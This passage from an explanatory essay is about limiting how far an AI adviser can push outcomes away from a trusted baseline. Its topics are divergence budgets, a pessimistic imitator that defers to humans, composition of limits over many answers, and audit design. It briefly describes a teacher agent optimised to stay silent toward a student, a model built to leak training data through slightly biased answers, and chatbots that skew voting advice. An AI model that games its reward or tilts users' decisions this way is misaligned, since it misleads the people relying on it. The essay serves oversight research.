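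This judgement about the training data does not rest on a count. The figure also strictly applies only to an agent that behaves this way in every conversation. If the 10-nat teacher did so in only half of them, a share of about one in two billion would be enough to keep it within the budget. The direct evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that a modest budget can turn a base model towards simple behaviour it would rarely produce by itself.

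Silence also has a short description whether or not it earns the most reward, so the experiment did not test the theorem's claim that the best policies for a reward tend to be simple. The reward was deliberately crude, and the outcome, a teacher ignoring a student, was rude but not dangerous.

### Other ways to measure the distance

Switching to a different measure of distance can make the problem worse. The total variation distance between two distributions is, in its usual form, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. A limit of 0.05 lets a system take 5 per cent of the probability from ordinary answers and move it to whichever answer earns the most. The distance is the same whether the baseline gives that answer often or almost never, so the probability of a harm could rise from one in a million under the baseline to 5 per cent.

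Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the expected reward become more likely. This holds even if the baseline is the trusted person and not an imitation. Limits on KL divergence and on the ratio both at least ensure that an action with zero probability under the baseline stays impossible.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every explanation that still has enough weight given the evidence so far, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the trusted person what to do instead of acting.

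Suppose three models of the panel fit its record about equally well.

| | A | B | C | D | Ask the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | – |
| Model 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | – |
| Average of the three | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | – |
| Lowest of the three | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If model 2 is correct, the panel recommends D 5 per cent of the time. A system that may give each answer up to three times as often as the average can recommend D 40 per cent of the time, eight times as often as the panel. If the limit is instead three times the lowest figure, the system can recommend D at most 15 per cent of the time, which is three times as often as the panel.

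As long as the imitator has kept the correct explanation, the pessimistic probability of any action cannot exceed the true one. Limiting the KL divergence or the ratio relative to the imitator then also limits it relative to the trusted person. The committee can make it as likely as it wishes that the imitator never discards the correct explanation by setting a low threshold for keeping explanations. A lower threshold keeps more explanations, which lowers the pessimistic probabilities further and leads to more questions.

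An earlier result by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that the questions become rarer. Specifically, the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, even over infinitely many steps. A system that asks at step t with probability 1/√t satisfies this condition, but it would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would never stop entirely.

Requests for help could be a serious obstacle for long texts. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.99 at every token, a 300-token justification has only about a 5 per cent chance of finishing without one. The trusted person must also be available to answer, and a system tied to human behaviour in this way may never find the best solutions that a more capable system could. Cohen and colleagues expect it to be "decently-superhuman" at most.

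Nobody yet knows how to build the pessimistic imitator efficiently, so they could not test it. Training several models and taking the lowest probability among them would be a practical approximation. But they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important explanations. Several networks trained on the same text might all make the same mistake about a contract above £10 million.

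The consensus sampling method that Kalai, Kalai and Zamir published in 2025 also gives no answer when models disagree, and it runs on ordinary models. It requires some of the models to be safe instead of requiring one explanation to be correct, which is easier to state but may be no easier to check. The Anchored Decoding method of 2026 avoids the gap between a person and an imitation in another way. Its baseline is a model trained only on permissively licensed text, which developers trust only not to reproduce books it has never seen. They know this from its training data, without having to predict what any person would do. The committee could not learn from a training set in the same way that a model would never recommend a contractor who is going to default.

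## Bounds over many answers

A town awards many contracts, and the committee may ask its model about all of them. A limit that looks strict for a single answer can allow almost anything over a long series of answers.

### How the limits add up

The surprisals of successive answers in a conversation add up, as those of the tokens in one answer do, provided that each is conditional on the earlier answers. For example, the panel recommends D one time in ten, but after recommending D once, it might recommend D again for the next contract half the time. Two recommendations of D then have a total surprisal of 3.32 + 1 = 4.32 bits, compared with 6.64 if the panel decided each contract independently.

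The model recommends A 2.25 times as often as the panel does, the largest ratio for any of the four letters. These ratios multiply when neither adviser takes earlier awards into account, so if the same four firms bid for ten contracts, the largest ratio for the whole series is 2.25^10, or about 3,325. Firm A would win all ten contracts about one time in 9,500 (0.40^10) on the panel's advice and 35 per cent of the time (0.90^10) on the model's.

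Lowering the limit per answer does not solve the problem if the number of answers is unlimited. Aloni Cohen (2025) proves this in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* for the copyright definition of Vyas and colleagues, which caps the ratio separately for each prompt. The baseline in the proof is a fair coin, which contains nothing from any protected work. For every cap above zero, there is a model that stays within the cap on every prompt and still lets a user recover its entire training data with probability above 99 per cent.

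A model can leak data over many answers by biasing the coin. With a cap of 0.01 bits, heads can come up 50.35 per cent of the time if one binary digit of the data is 1, and 49.65 per cent if it is 0. A user who repeats the prompt 200,000 times and counts the heads will get that digit wrong only about once in 1,000 attempts. Such a model is built only to leak data, and Cohen accepts that the definition may give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

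Cohen's own definition covers the whole interaction. It compares what a user finally produces, after any number of prompts, with what the same user would have produced with a model trained without the copyrighted work. Developers can meet this definition by training the model with differential privacy, if no protected expression appears in more than one item of the training data. The privacy limit then applies to the training, so further prompts do not use it up.

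### The composition theorems

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results about a group without revealing much about any one member. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. The number is harmless by itself, but if it rises on the day someone joins the company, the two facts together reveal a pregnancy. Privacy researchers have therefore studied closely how small leaks accumulate.

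A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of each possible output by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction. For advice, the model and the baseline take the place of the two versions of the data:

e^−ε ≤ p(answer) / q(answer) ≤ e^ε

Here ε is in nats, so an ε of 0.01 means that each answer's probability is within about 1 per cent of its baseline probability. The influence bound needed only the upper limit on each probability.

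The ratios for separate answers multiply, so n answers with a limit of ε each have a total limit of nε. For 10,000 answers with an ε of 0.01, the total limit is 100 nats, which allows a ratio of e^100, a number with 44 digits. Steinke shows that no general rule can give a smaller limit that holds for every output. But outputs that reach the limit are extremely rare. In his example, k random noise terms must all be positive, which happens with probability 2^−k.

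The advanced composition theorem gives a much smaller limit by allowing a small failure probability δ. For any outcome E,

P_p(E) ≤ e^ε′ × P_q(E) + δ, where ε′ = ε × √(2n × ln(1/δ)) + nε(e^ε − 1).

The two terms of ε′ come from treating the logarithm of each answer's ratio as a step between −ε and ε. The average step is the KL divergence per answer, which is at most ε(e^ε − 1), or about 0.0001 in the example, so the averages add up to at most about 1 nat over 10,000 answers. The steps also vary by chance, but they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically within about 1 nat of its average. The square-root term allows 5.26 nats for this variation, and the probability of exceeding that is at most one in a million. The two terms total about 6.3 nats, a factor of roughly 520.

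| Answers (ε = 0.01, δ = one in a million) | Plain rule (nats) | Advanced theorem (nats) | Factor from the smaller figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 | 520 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 153 | a number with 67 digits |

With 10,000 answers, the chance of an outcome can rise from one in a million under the baseline to about 0.05 per cent. If its baseline chance is one in a billion, the limit is 1.5 in a million, and δ accounts for two thirds of that. The committee should therefore choose a δ well below the probability it would accept for the worst outcome.

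A tighter formula in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) reduces the 6.3 nats to 5.76, which corresponds to a factor of about 316. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) gives the basic result that n answers, each with limit ε and failure probability δ, have totals of at most nε and nδ. A failure probability of one in a million per answer therefore adds up to at most 1 per cent over 10,000 answers.

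The committee can also work backwards from a total. To keep the factor for 10,000 answers to 2, with a δ of one in a million, it would need an ε of about 0.0013 per answer, compared with 0.00007 under the plain rule.

A total is useful only if it covers the whole period that matters. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined the code that collected data such as new words and emojis from Apple computers. Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 and renewed that allowance every day. One day's allowance corresponds to a factor of nearly nine million, and a month's to 480 nats. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues from this case that what a budget covers and how long it lasts matter more than its exact size. The same applies to the KL budget in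 the silent-teacher experiment, where the total, rather than the amount per token, limited the system.

### What carries over to advice

The theorems apply to any two sources, so they hold for advisers as well as databases. They also hold when the reader chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (2023) proves that this does not worsen the basic limit.

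However, the limit on each answer must hold whatever the earlier answers were. For example, a baseline might answer "yes" or "no" by tossing a fair coin each time, while a model tosses one coin and gives the result as all 10,000 answers. Each answer considered alone is equally likely under both, so the ratio of its probabilities is exactly 1. But a series of 10,000 "yes" answers has probability 1/2 under the model and 2^−10,000 under the baseline. After the first answer, each repeat of it is twice as likely under the model as under the baseline, a difference of 0.69 nats per answer.

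In privacy work, designers add random noise of a known size and can prove that ε is small. Nobody adds such noise to a model's advice, so the committee would have to establish ε for every question it might ask. The model and the panel also differ too much for the advanced theorem to help. The panel recommends D ten times as often as the model does, so ε would have to be at least 2.30, and at that size the advanced formula always gives a higher limit than the plain rule. For two language models writing long texts, ε would usually be far larger.

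The influence bound's own assumption, that the model affects outcomes only through its answers, still applies too.

### One reader, many readers and a shared outcome

The number of answers to count depends on the outcome. If one committee questions a model repeatedly, every answer can affect the committee's final decision, so they all count. Earlier answers also help the committee choose better questions, just as a series of harmless-looking questions can extract a secret. The same problem arose with the two 5-bit Oracles, where there were only two answers.

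If a million people each ask one question, and each person's result depends only on the answer that person receives, the limits do not accumulate for any individual. With an ε of 0.01, a harm that would affect 1 per cent of them under the baseline can affect at most about 1.01 per cent. The expected number of people harmed can therefore rise by up to about 100, from 10,000 to 10,100, even though no individual's risk changes much.

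An election result depends on the combined answers that all voters receive. Suppose there are two parties, voters always follow their adviser, and a baseline recommends each party half the time. A model with an ε of 0.01 can recommend one party about 50.5 per cent of the time. Among 10,000 voters, this gives that party an expected lead of 100 votes, about as large as the typical chance variation. The party's probability of leading rises from 50 to 84 per cent.

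Among a million voters, the expected lead is about 10,000 votes, while the typical chance variation is 1,000. A lead of at least 5,000 votes would occur about three times in ten million under the baseline, but is practically certain with the model. This is because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while chance variation grows only with its square root. The 153 nats in the table are therefore due partly to a real danger and partly to the looseness of the formula.

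Using many independent advisers would reduce this danger because their tilts would partly cancel, whereas a single model tilts all its readers the same way. If 1,000 advisers each served 1,000 of these voters, and each had a 1 per cent tilt in a random direction, the combined lead would typically be only about 300 votes.

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with established online voting tools. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56 per cent of cases, whatever the user asked, and that one chatbot did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The authority's deputy head, Monique Verdier, said that this pushed voters towards parties that did not necessarily match their views, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch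 watchdog* (2025). A survey in University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) found that 17.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

To turn the 56 per cent into a probability ratio, we would need to know how often a fair adviser would put those two parties first for the same users. If it did so 28 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 2, or 0.69 nats per answer, nearly 70 times the ε in the example. The figures also don't include how many people followed the advice. And because the chatbots favoured two rival parties, the gains to each may have partly offset each other in the contest between those two, at the expense of all the other parties.

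### Choosing after seeing the answers

Someone who searches 10,000 answers can nearly always find a remarkable one. If the panel gives a certain kind of answer one time in 10,000, that answer has a surprisal of 13.3 bits, but it has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the search. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the probability by the number of answers searched. In bits, this means subtracting log2(10,000), or 13.3, which reduces the answer's surprisal to zero.

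*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains the correction in terms of money. A scientist tests 20 chemicals and bets a dollar on each test, which pays 20 dollars if it succeeds. If only the last test succeeds, she has bet 20 dollars and received 20, so she has gained nothing.

The paper uses the same approach to test whether a stated distribution really produced some results. A sceptic bets at the odds that the distribution implies, and the factor by which the stake grows is a probability ratio. Suppose the committee suspects that the panel has started copying the model's answers. The committee bets according to the model's probabilities, and ten recommendations of A in a row multiply its stake by 3,325. If the panel were still making its own choices, the probability of a factor at least that large would be at most 1 in 3,325.

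This works only if the committee declares each bet before it sees the answer. Otherwise it could wait for the ten letters and then claim to have predicted that series. The claimed winnings would be at least 9,500 times the stake for any ten letters, since the panel's most probable series, ten A's, pays the least, and the panel would look guilty every time. The committee may still use earlier answers to decide how to bet on the next one.

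Choosing the reference distribution from a short list after seeing the answer carries a smaller penalty, which the committee can calculate. Someone who picks whichever of the committee's four distributions makes the answer most probable would use 0.90 for A, 0.30 for B, and 0.25 for both C and D. These figures add to 1.70, so they are not a probability distribution, and no prefix code has the code lengths they imply. Dividing each by 1.70 corrects this and adds 0.77 bits to every surprisal, so "D" has 2.77 bits instead of 2.00.

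*Theory as data compression* (2026) describes this method, normalised maximum likelihood, which has the smallest possible worst-case excess over the source that fits best in hindsight. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) explains that some excess is unavoidable because nobody can know the best-fitting distribution in advance.

The influence bound holds for all four distributions at once without the extra 0.77 bits, so the committee may use the lowest of its four limits if it knows the default rate for each distribution. But if those rates are estimates from past contracts, the lowest limit may come from a rate that is too low by chance.

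Repeated audits create a similar problem. If developers revise a model after every failed audit and stop when it passes, each audit gives a bad version another chance to pass. If that chance is 5 per cent each time, the total over ten audits can reach 50 per cent. Dwork and colleagues limit this risk by using the fact that a record of this kind is short. Ten audits that stop at the first pass can test only ten versions, however the developers use the results, so allowing a 0.5 per cent chance per audit keeps the total to 5 per cent. For an auditor who finds no false statements in 10,000 answers, allowing this lower chance raises the limit on the rate of false statements from 0.03 to 0.053 per cent.

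The committee can avoid most of these errors if, before seeing any answers, it writes down the reference distribution, the outcome it is concerned about, and which answers it will examine. If it plans to examine all of them, it should also fix the number of answers in advance and correct for that number. It can still treat an unexpected pattern in the answers as a prediction and test it on new ones.
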